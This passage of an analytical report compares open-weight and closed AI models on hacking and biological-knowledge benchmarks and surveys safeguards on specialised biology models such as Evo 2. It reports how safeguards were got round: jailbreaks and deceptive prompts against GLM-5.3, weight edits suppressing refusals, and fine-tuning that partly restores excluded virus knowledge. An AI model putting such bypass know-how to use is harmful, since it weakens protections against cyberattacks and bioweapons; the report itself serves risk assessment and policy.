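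Anthropic also ran 100 tasks from a private benchmark. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of them and Mythos Preview on 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on none. Kumari adds that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 also failed every task. Four and six successes are too few to show which of the top two models is better, but they do distinguish both from the models that had none.

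The gap is wider on another benchmark, ExploitGym, which uses 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs. Cheng and colleagues report that, with two hours for each flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 exploited 105 in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 exploited 181 and 247. On this test, GLM-5.3 is far ahead of the closed frontier of February (Opus 4.6) but behind that of April (Mythos Preview). The comparison is rough, because My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the company adjusted its time limits for each model's speed.

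Z.ai and Anthropic both benefit from a high score for GLM-5.3, because Z.ai sells the model and Anthropic has been arguing that powerful open-weight models are dangerous. CAISI, which sells no models, concluded on September 17 that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI also found GLM-5.3's ability to automate exploits similar to that of Mythos. These findings make the near-match on ExploitBench more credible than either company's claims alone would.

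The lag in writing exploits can shrink suddenly because developers can train for this skill directly. A program can check whether an exploit works, so a developer can give a model thousands of practice problems and reward its successes without a human marking each one. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. The company kept the same base model as GLM-5.2 and only extended the later training. Z.ai reports that the number of ExploitGym tasks solved within two hours rose from 29 with GLM-5.2 to 105 with GLM-5.3. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos to become widely available in 6 to 12 months. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 a little over three months after that forecast.

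### Completing long attacks

On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, and the most reliable of them finished in six and seven runs out of ten.

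Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. About 24% of the time, a model with a true success rate of 25% would succeed at most once in ten runs. Kimi K3's true success rate could therefore be well above one in ten, or below it.

Long attacks magnify small differences in skill. Suppose an attack has n steps, that the model succeeds at each with probability p, and that a single failure ends the attempt. The probability of finishing is then

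P = pⁿ.

A model needs a success rate of about 93.1% per step to finish a 32-step attack in one run out of ten, and about 98.9% to finish in seven out of ten. Fewer than six percentage points per step therefore separate a model that usually fails from one that usually succeeds. This is only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 looks more like a single obstacle it couldn't get past.

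Irregular's benchmark CyScenarioBench also consists of long attacks, with scenarios that draw on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once each, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one, in August. In an earlier test, Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found GLM-5.2 strongest on short technical tasks.

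Closed models have improved quickly from a similar starting point. GPT-5.3-Codex completed no scenario from start to finish, according to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since completed nine of ten, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Realtid reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 12 of 12. Irregular cautions that these tests were not identical to GLM-5.3's.

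The gap looks smaller in a study by Vals, an AI evaluation company, which WIRED reported in November. Vals built two simulated networks, one where the model had to break into a company through its public website and another where it had to break into one company to reach a second. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the goals overall, compared with 81% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which is available only to approved partners. In the harder scenario, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 goals and the DeepSeek model achieved 21.

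The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes the overall figures as averages over the two scenarios. If both count equally, the implied results for the easier one are about 78% for DeepSeek and 75% for OpenAI's model. DeepSeek was therefore slightly ahead on the simpler network and 19 points behind on the one that required a longer route. Vals also measured partial progress, and a model can achieve two thirds of the goals without completing an attack. The study compares two models at one moment, so it doesn't measure the lag in months.

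### Why CAISI and Epoch AI disagree about GLM-5.3

CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind the leading American models at hacking, according to The Straits Times. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) reports a longer lag, based on Epoch AI's hacking index, the Cyber ECI, though it also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models.

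The difference of two or three months matters more than usual because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, four months before GLM-5.3's release in August. Six to seven months before that release, in January or February, the best closed models could barely write exploits. If Lee and Barry count from the release, they and CAISI disagree about whether GLM-5.3 has reached the level of Mythos Preview. If they count back from their own publication in October, the matching date is also March or April, and most of the disagreement disappears.

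The choice of tests could also explain it. The Cyber ECI combined about fifteen benchmarks when Epoch AI introduced it in June. Most measure some form of exploit writing, but they also include AISI's ranges, Irregular's scenarios, attacks on websites and on cryptocurrency contracts, and one test of defence. CAISI based its hacking score for GLM-5.2 on far fewer benchmarks, with ExploitBench prominent among them. A model trained heavily on exploit writing would probably look closer to the frontier on a narrow set of tests like CAISI's than on a broad one.

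Even the broad index measures individual models imprecisely. Epoch AI calculated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some early comparisons found the two models about equal, partly because the testers used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. It is unsurprising, with intervals this wide, that estimates of the lag differ by two or three months.

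### Refusals and prices

UK AISI and CAISI tested the capabilities of closed models with the safeguards that run outside the model, such as classifiers, switched off. This is the right comparison for measuring how long those safeguards keep a capability from people, but it overstates what the public can get from closed models. The open-weight models kept their refusal training, which made little difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's short problems, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios.

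CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 help to explain why. The model refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench. Security professionals also write exploits to test their own systems, so the task alone doesn't show bad intent, and a model that refuses only requests with openly malicious language will comply.

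Anthropic found something similar with GLM-5.3, which refused blunt requests for harmful help about as often as Anthropic's own models did. Fasano and colleagues still got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, which failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. According to Tom's Hardware, the 64% came from a deceptive prompt alone. After Anthropic edited the weights to suppress refusals, GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests. These results show that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak, but they are less conclusive about Claude's, because Anthropic was testing its own product and a determined attacker would try other techniques.

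Open-weight models are often much cheaper to use for hacking, though this depends on the model. At the developers' advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 for each short AISI problem that both solved every time. In the same kind of comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attempt in Vals' test cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. In A Security's test, each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $9.54 to $31.85 with the closed models. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49 per flaw, slightly more than the cheapest closed model. These figures leave out some costs of a full scan.

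Exploits can also be cheap. Anthropic had the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combine two publicly known flaws into a working exploit, which took the model eight hours and a person 20 minutes. Kumari reports that it cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Exploits for harder targets cost more. Epoch AI estimates that those GLM-5.3 built for the Firefox browser cost roughly $1,000 each.

Low prices make up for low success rates if an attacker can keep trying. At GLM-5.3's rate of 12% on ExploitBench, a complete exploit takes about eight attempts on average, if the model can exploit the flaw at all. Nobody else notices the failures, because the attacker can run the target software on a private machine. But a failed attempt inside a company's network may alert its defenders, so reliability matters much more in a long attack than in writing an exploit.

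### How long Mythos Preview's lead lasted

Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. How long its lead over open-weight models lasted depends on what counts as catching up.

One possible endpoint for measuring the lag is the first complete run of "The Last Ones". Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of AISI's ranges and GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and AISI's earlier tests. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs. Moonshot planned to publish its weights by July 27, 111 days (just over three and a half months) after April 7.

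Another standard for a match is a similar rate of complete exploits. Kimi K3 doesn't meet it, because it achieved none on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 does, if its 50 successes are close enough to Mythos Preview's 56. GLM-5.3's weights came out on August 28, which makes the lag 143 days, or four months and three weeks. A stricter reader could reject this date, because GLM-5.3 solved only 105 ExploitGym tasks in two hours, while Mythos Preview solved 157.

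Matching Mythos Preview's reliability in long attacks is harder. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on CyScenarioBench, according to Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. Even if it had succeeded in every run of those three, it would have completed only 23% of its runs, assuming each scenario was run equally often. Its true share is probably lower. If the two models faced scenarios of about equal difficulty, then GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model Irregular had tested by October, was still less reliable than Mythos Preview had been in April.

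| What ends the lead | First open-weight model to do it | Date of weights | Length of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete run of "The Last Ones" | Kimi K3 | planned by July 27 | about 3.6 months |
| A similar rate of complete exploits on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | August 28 | about 4.7 months |
| Similar reliability on CyScenarioBench | none by October | | more than 6 months |

The second and third rows concern different uses. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview had lost most of their value by the end of August against attackers who want exploits and can fail in private. In October, the restrictions still withheld some advantage from attackers who want a model to carry out a long attack with little supervision. That advantage may be smaller in practice than the table suggests, because these tests measure models working alone, and a skilled attacker can step in whenever the model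 gets stuck.

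## The lag in tests of biological and chemical knowledge

There is far less public evidence on biology and chemistry than on hacking. UK AISI's first public analysis of the lag covers only hacking, and UK AISI and CAISI focused on hacking again when they tested Kimi K3. A rough estimate can start from 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each decided that a new model needed stronger safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. Open-weight models seem to have matched those models about eight to thirteen months later, though the comparisons behind that range are poor.

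### The dates on the closed side

Under Anthropic's policy, a model must have stronger safeguards if it reaches a capability threshold, or if the company can't yet show that it is far enough below one. Until May 2025, all Anthropic's models had its second level of protection, ASL-2, which includes training to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The next level, ASL-3, is meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers from misusing the model or stealing its weights.

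In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company had prepared the safeguards in advance and had not determined whether Opus 4 required them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the previous model didn't need them, but that the company expected a growing risk that its next ones would.

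OpenAI followed on July 17, 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* treats it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and called the decision precautionary. The *GPT-5* system card treats the reasoning version of GPT-5, released that August, the same way. A year later, the *GPT-5.6 August Update* did the same for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna.

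Anthropic has since introduced two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, which concerns novel weapons.

The 2025 dates therefore show when each company could no longer rule out a danger, which may have been well before its models became dangerous. OpenAI gave GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 the same label although they came out about a year apart, so the label can't show how much the later model had improved at biology.

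### Closed models against human experts

Test scores could fill that gap. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio runs four question-and-answer tests and compares models with human specialists. Its Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, some with images, and leaves out openly hazardous material. The other three cover molecular biology, selected human pathogens, and knowledge that only a handful of experts have.

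In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. It scored 52% on the virology test, higher than every specialist who took the test and every other model SecureBio had tested. Those models included leading open-weight ones, so the best open-weight models were behind GPT-5.5 on that test in April.

Claude Opus 4, the model that matters most for the lag, refused so many questions that it has no reliable score on this scale for an open-weight model to match. It declined more than half of the molecular biology test and more than 90% of the pathogen test. On the questions it answered, it scored higher than GPT-5.5, which was almost a year newer. Those questions were probably easier, though Opus 4 may really have been better.

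Small differences between scores don't mean much either. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model 68% on the test of rare expert knowledge, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 therefore scored about 59%, but its pre-release version had scored 53% in April. A different version or set-up of the same model apparently changed the score by about six points, while the virology score rose by only about two points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

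### How close open-weight models have come

The most direct comparison comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluated GLM-5.2. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. It is unclear from this report how much of the finding comes from biology, or how SaferAI converted scores into months. GLM-5.2 came out about two months after GPT-5.5 and was still behind it, so it must lag GPT-5.5 by more than two months.

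Open-weight models nearly match closed ones on general science questions. CAISI gave several models GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GLM-5.2 got 91% right, the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and four points below GPT-5.5. On a set of science olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, GPT-5.5 79% and Mythos Preview 83%, each with a standard error of about three points. Neither test covers weapons or laboratory work, and every strong model scores above 90% on GPQA Diamond, which leaves little room for a lag to show.

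The gap is clearer in *BioStudyBench* (2026), which gives models 25 tasks based on biomedical studies published after their training. Given the data and suitable tools, GLM-5.3 passed an average of 81% of the tasks over three attempts. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each passed 95%, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93%. GLM-5.3 beat one closed model, GPT-6 Luna, which passed 75%. OpenAI had treated an earlier model in that line, GPT-5.6 Luna, as High in biology and chemistry. This suggests that GLM-5.3 does not fall far short of the High category, but it doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 belongs there, because the tasks are ordinary research and the difference between 81% and 75% is less than two tasks.

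Open-weight models also refuse less. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful applications) in SaferAI's runs. In CAISI's tests, it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. Well-known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a wrong answer scores the same as an equally detailed correct one.

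Closed models don't refuse everything they should. With its safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts in SecureBio's BioTIER test, where the best models refuse more than 90%. Open-weight models also vary in how readily they comply. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the American company's first open-weight model refused or redirected 89% of harmful requests. That is an average over many kinds of harm, so the figure for biology alone could be quite different.

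### A rough estimate

If GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, it had presumably passed the models that worried developers in mid-2025. People could download it from June 16, 2026, about 13 months after Anthropic released Opus 4 and 11 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. Both figures are upper limits on the lag, because an earlier open-weight model may have reached the same level without anyone publishing a test of it.

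A second estimate uses models' general ability. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High from its release in August 2025. Kimi K2.6, the first open-weight model to pass it on Epoch AI's index, came out eight and a half months later. This estimate assumes that open-weight models' knowledge of biology improves as fast as their general ability.

Little evidence shows how much shorter the true lag could be. In August 2025, OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for misuse and concluded that even after this training it fell short of the company's High capability threshold, but this test covered only one model.

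The range is therefore about eight to thirteen months, but it is much less reliable than the estimates for hacking. The first calculation relies on a second-hand report of one evaluation, and the second uses no biology test. Neither compares an open-weight model with Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent on the same biological questions. Still, it seems fairly likely that by the summer of 2026 anyone could download a model with about as much biological knowledge as the ones that prompted the new safeguards a year earlier.

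### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much such knowledge helps people in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, they studied 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI models.

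The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks, which together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers. These included Claude Opus 4 and o3, which is closely related to ChatGPT agent. The trial therefore tested models roughly as capable as those for which developers had just strengthened their safeguards.

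The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. 69% of AI users succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, but chance could explain that too (P = 0.059). That difference was statistically significant among participants who attended nearly every session.

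After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a reduction of about a quarter and more than a doubling. AI users also tended to get further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

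The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but few people succeeded in either group. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The result is good evidence against a dramatic effect on novices but weak evidence against a moderate one.

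It still fell short of expectations. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it.

Experts write the questions in tests such as SecureBio's and use the right technical terms, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. In the trial, the models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. By the end, AI users had less faith in the models' help than they'd had in the second week, while people without AI had become more convinced that they were missing out.

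The trial was in some ways easier than making a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks that participants never had to join into one project. But it may also understate the risk, because the participants weren't skilled at using AI, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis, and models have improved since. There doesn't seem to be a comparable trial with 2026 models.

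The trial also doesn't measure the effect on people who already have training. SecureBio's biologists used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and judged that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, though it still needed human judgement. Their impression didn't come from a controlled comparison, but it suggests that trained people may gain more from open-weight models than novices do.

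### Why the hacking lag does not carry over

The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking can't be applied to biology, because the two fields differ too much.

Developers can quickly train models to hack because a computer can check each exploit, but a laboratory experiment takes days or weeks and needs someone to carry it out. Developers could instead reward correct answers to biology questions, but that might raise test scores faster than it improves practical advice.

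Biology also seems to depend more on what a model already knows. Without access to the data, GLM-5.3 passed 27% of the tasks in *BioStudyBench*, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 24% for Qwen3.8 27B, a far smaller open-weight model. With data and tools, GLM-5.3 was much closer to Astra. If that pattern holds beyond these 25 tasks, open-weight models are further behind in recalling biology than in reasoning about material they are given. The lag would then be smaller for an attacker who can supply the right documents than for one who relies on the model's memory.

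Developers can also influence the lag by choosing what to train their models on. A developer who wants a good programming model can leave hazardous biology out of the training data with little effect on its programming ability, but much of the knowledge needed for hacking is also needed for programming. SecureBio designed BioTIER partly to help developers decide what to exclude. If several open-weight developers excluded hazardous biology, the lag in biology could grow while the lag in hacking stayed the same.

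Finally, an open-weight model that matches a closed one helps an attacker less in biology than in hacking. A model with access to a computer can write an exploit and run it with little human help. In biology, a person still has to obtain materials and make the experiment work, and the trial shows how often that fails. A closed model's safeguards may therefore lose their value against hacking almost as soon as an open-weight model catches up, while in biology other obstacles remain.

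Some of the help a general assistant gives may come from specialised tools rather than its own knowledge. SecureBio also tests whether assistants can operate specialised models of proteins, and GPT-5.6 Sol got the best results so far on every task it did not refuse. An open-weight assistant that knows less biology could narrow the gap by using the same tools.

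## Open specialised scientific models

The protein tools that GPT-5.6 Sol operated in SecureBio's tests belong to a large group of specialised scientific models. These learn from data such as genomes, protein structures and chemical compounds, whereas chat models learn mostly from text. Universities build most of them and often publish them openly. For some of their capabilities there may be no lag, because the first model to have the capability is one anyone can download.

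### What the models do

Evo 2 is a large genome model that the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, developed with Nvidia and several universities and released in February 2025. Biologists write a genome as a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, one for each chemical unit of DNA. Evo 2 learned by repeatedly predicting the next letter, much as a chat model learns to predict the next word. According to the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the training data contained 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes.

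Researchers can use the trained model to predict whether a mutation is harmful. If changing one letter makes the model assign a much lower probability to a stretch of DNA, the change is probably harmful, because evolution tends to remove harmful changes. On variants of BRCA1, a gene associated with breast cancer, Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at telling harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones. Researchers can also give the model the beginning of a sequence and have it generate the rest.

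Protein models work with chains of amino acids instead of DNA. Some design new proteins that attach to a chosen spot on another protein, which is useful for making drugs. Other models design small drug-like molecules, or predict from a virus's genetic sequence how easily it spreads and which drugs it resists. A health agency could use such a prediction to prepare for a new strain, but someone who wants to cause harm could also use it.

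Users give these models a sequence and get back a number or another sequence. Refusal training suits chat models because people make requests in words, which often reveal their purpose, but a protein sequence doesn't show whether the person who entered it wants to make a vaccine or a toxin. And ChatGPT's refusal to help with a virus doesn't stop someone who can run a virus model directly.

Specialised models are also small. Most of those in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and the largest training runs in biology used about a hundredth of the computing power of the largest runs for general models. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data holds the field back more than a shortage of computers does. This helps explain why universities can still build most of the specialised models, although they long ago stopped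 competing to build the best chat model.

Publishing the results is normal academic practice, and *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* argues that open models let other researchers examine, reproduce and extend the work. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's survey are fine-tuned versions of an earlier model, and 58 of them build on ESM-2, a single family of protein models.

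### When the open model comes first

If an open-weight model is the first to have a capability, safeguards on closed models never kept that capability from anyone. There is some evidence that open models lead this field. Brixi and colleagues estimate that the larger version of Evo 2 took about twice as much computing to train as the biggest version of the protein model ESM3, the largest closed biology model they listed. But more computing doesn't guarantee a better model, and the two do different jobs. Epoch AI also has little information about what drug companies build for their own use, so those companies may have better closed models.

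A few prominent models are partly closed. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper about a model of viral proteins, mentions that the public web server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, does not process certain viral proteins. The developers of ESM3 kept its largest version closed and published an open version trained on data from which they had filtered viruses and some dangerous pathogens. Open models could lag behind these partly closed ones in capability, as open chat models lag behind closed ones.

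Nobody seems to have measured how far open specialised scientific models lag closed ones. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, says that researchers lack basic measurements of what biological models can do and how quickly that is changing. Many capabilities are already open, but without something like the Epoch Capabilities Index for these models, one cannot say how many months ahead any closed model is.

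### How many have safeguards

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, surveyed these tools for their Global Risk Index and identified more than 1,100 released since 2019, according to *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). The index rates tools on how useful their capabilities would be for misuse, how mature they are, and how easily people can get them. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't name the tools that reached the final assessment, presumably because a ranked list would help people who want to misuse them.

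Epoch AI's survey is newer and covers releases since September 2024. Its searches returned about 34,000 papers. Language models discarded the irrelevant ones and extracted details from the rest, leaving 1,196 models. Staff reviewed the 72 most notable models by hand and checked every entry that listed a safeguard.

Only 3.2% of the models in the survey had any documented safeguard. Leading chat models such as GPT-5.2 raise this figure, since 95% of them had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the rest. These percentages imply that about 17 of the more than 1,100 specialised models had a safeguard. About 11 of the 17 used some safety technique after the main training, about six were trained on filtered data, and one filtered requests or answers while running. Only about a dozen specialised models came with a formal risk assessment.

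These numbers probably leave out a few safeguards. The manual check could remove safeguards that the software had wrongly reported, but it couldn't add any that the software had missed or that the paper didn't mention. Even if the true share were twice as high, it would be under 3%.

A low share of models with safeguards is less alarming if most of the models are harmless. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, sets aside many tools for analysis and quality control and concentrates on those that help to design organisms or plan experiments. The number of risky models with safeguards would be more useful, but Epoch AI's public figures don't show it. Epoch AI also did not try to assess whether the safeguards work.

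In the same survey, about 58% of the models come with code for running them and 46% with their training data, but only 23% come with weights. The figure for weights may be too low, because the survey used software to read papers, and researchers sometimes post weights online without saying so in the paper. Withholding weights is also a weaker barrier for these models than for one as large as GLM-5.3, because they are small enough that another laboratory can often reproduce them if the training code and data are public.

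### What Evo 2 left out

Evo 2's developers published its weights, code and training data. Before training, they excluded the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants) to avoid spreading the ability to design or alter viruses dangerous to humans. They worked on the exclusion with outside experts who had raised concerns about misuse after the first Evo model.

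Someone with the weights can remove a model's refusals but can't recover knowledge the model never learned. Brixi and colleagues tested whether the exclusion had worked, and found that Evo 2 was poor at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses. Its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses were unrelated to how well those proteins worked in laboratory tests, and when the testers tried to make it write such proteins, the results were close to random. Arc Institute's announcement said the developers had ensured that the model would not give productive answers about these pathogens, but Brixi and colleagues warned in their paper that further training on a specific task might undo the protection.

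Two studies in late 2025 examined that warning. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) further trained the smaller version of Evo 2 on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on others. The model quickly and cheaply regained the ability to predict sequences from close relatives of the viruses it had seen. It improved much less on more distant relatives, and in one case hardly at all. An attacker would therefore need suitable data about viruses fairly similar to the one of interest.

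Wei and colleagues also found that Evo 2 contained some relevant information before any further training. They could use its internal representations to predict the effects of mutations in human viruses about as well as with a protein model whose training data had not excluded such viruses. Evo 2 was trained on a vast range of other organisms, and some of what it learned apparently carries over to viruses left out of its training data.

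*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result. Two of its authors had also worked on Evo 2. After further training on human-infecting viruses, Evo 2 became better at predicting others that it hadn't seen. On one task relevant to misuse, it scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. The paper concludes that further training can restore the missing capabilities "to some degree".

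Someone willing to retrain the model can therefore undo the exclusion, but the recovered capability was weak. In a plain-language summary, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) puts the correlation between the model's predictions and measured effects at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and calls this far too low for reliable malicious use. A model without the exclusion did no better in the paper's comparison, so the weakness of today's models seems to be the main limit on misuse for this task. That limit is uncomfortable to rely on because models improve, and anyone who finds a better training method can apply it to the copies of Evo 2 they already have.

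Evo 2 is more capable with bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, which its developers kept in the training data. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the Evo models to help design complete phage genomes, and that 16 of the designs became working viruses that killed *E. coli*. Doctors might one day use such phages against infections that resist antibiotics. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* cautions that Evo 2 can't necessarily design a viable phage by itself. Still, the experiment suggests that excluding data on other viruses removed a capability that was worth removing.

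Other developers have since built models for the subject that Evo 2 excludes. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* introduces LucaVirus, a virology model, and cites biosafety as one reason Evo and ESM have been of limited use in that field. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models whose training data include human pathogens. The developers argue that these models pose much less risk than Evo because they produce numerical summaries for analysis and don't write new sequences. The *Protein Set Transformer* paper makes a similar case and adds that only 0.2% of the viruses in the model's training data infect people.

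These arguments have some force, but the developers are assessing their own work, and a model that can't write sequences may still make useful predictions. Wei and colleagues obtained their predictions from numerical summaries of just this sort. A single developer also can't solve the problem by leaving out data on viruses. Virologists need models that work well on viruses, so other groups have a good scientific reason to include the data.

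### Agents that can run the tools

Many biologists answer that a design on a computer harms nobody. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model is one small step towards an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then make, test and release the agent. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* adds that each stage between a digital design and a real threat gives defenders another chance to reduce the risk. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is consistent with this view, since novices with chat models did no better on its main measure than those without them.

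Expertise is a separate matter from laboratory work and materials. Part of it is choosing the right software, preparing the data and getting the program to run, and a general AI agent might do all of that for a user who can't.

Lee and colleagues, also at RAND, tested seven leading agents, some closed and some open-weight. They first asked the agents which tool suits a given job. Many agents scored around 80% on plain questions, such as which tool can design a protein. All of them did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out what kind of tool it required.

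The agents then had to operate two tools, one that predicts how viruses evade immunity and one that designs proteins. They had to navigate each tool's code, recognise what information was missing and carry out basic operations. They often succeeded, but most did not succeed every time, and success depended on the protein involved. Many failures came from mishandled data or other mistakes made while working alone. Giving an agent more biological detail did not reliably help, so even a knowledgeable user might not know how to get a good result.

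The tasks were deliberately simple and covered only the first steps of a project. Lee and colleagues tested agents rather than people, so the study can't show how much an agent would help a novice. It does show that the skill needed to run these tools is no longer a dependable barrier. An agent that succeeds half the time is good enough for a user who can recognise a failure and try again, though a novice may not recognise one.

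The closed models often declined the tasks, or filters blocked their answers, particularly when viral proteins were involved. These safeguards affect only people who need an agent's help to run a specialised model. For them, the safeguards last until an open-weight agent can do the same work, which depends on how far open general models lag closed ones.

The lag is probably short for tasks this simple. Guerra's team found that the capabilities of several open-weight models were quite comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Closed agents probably keep some advantage on harder work, since GPT-5.6 Sol led in SecureBio's tests. No safeguard delays a trained biologist who has an open tool, but a novice may have to wait some months for a good enough open-weight agent. Both must then do the same laboratory work.

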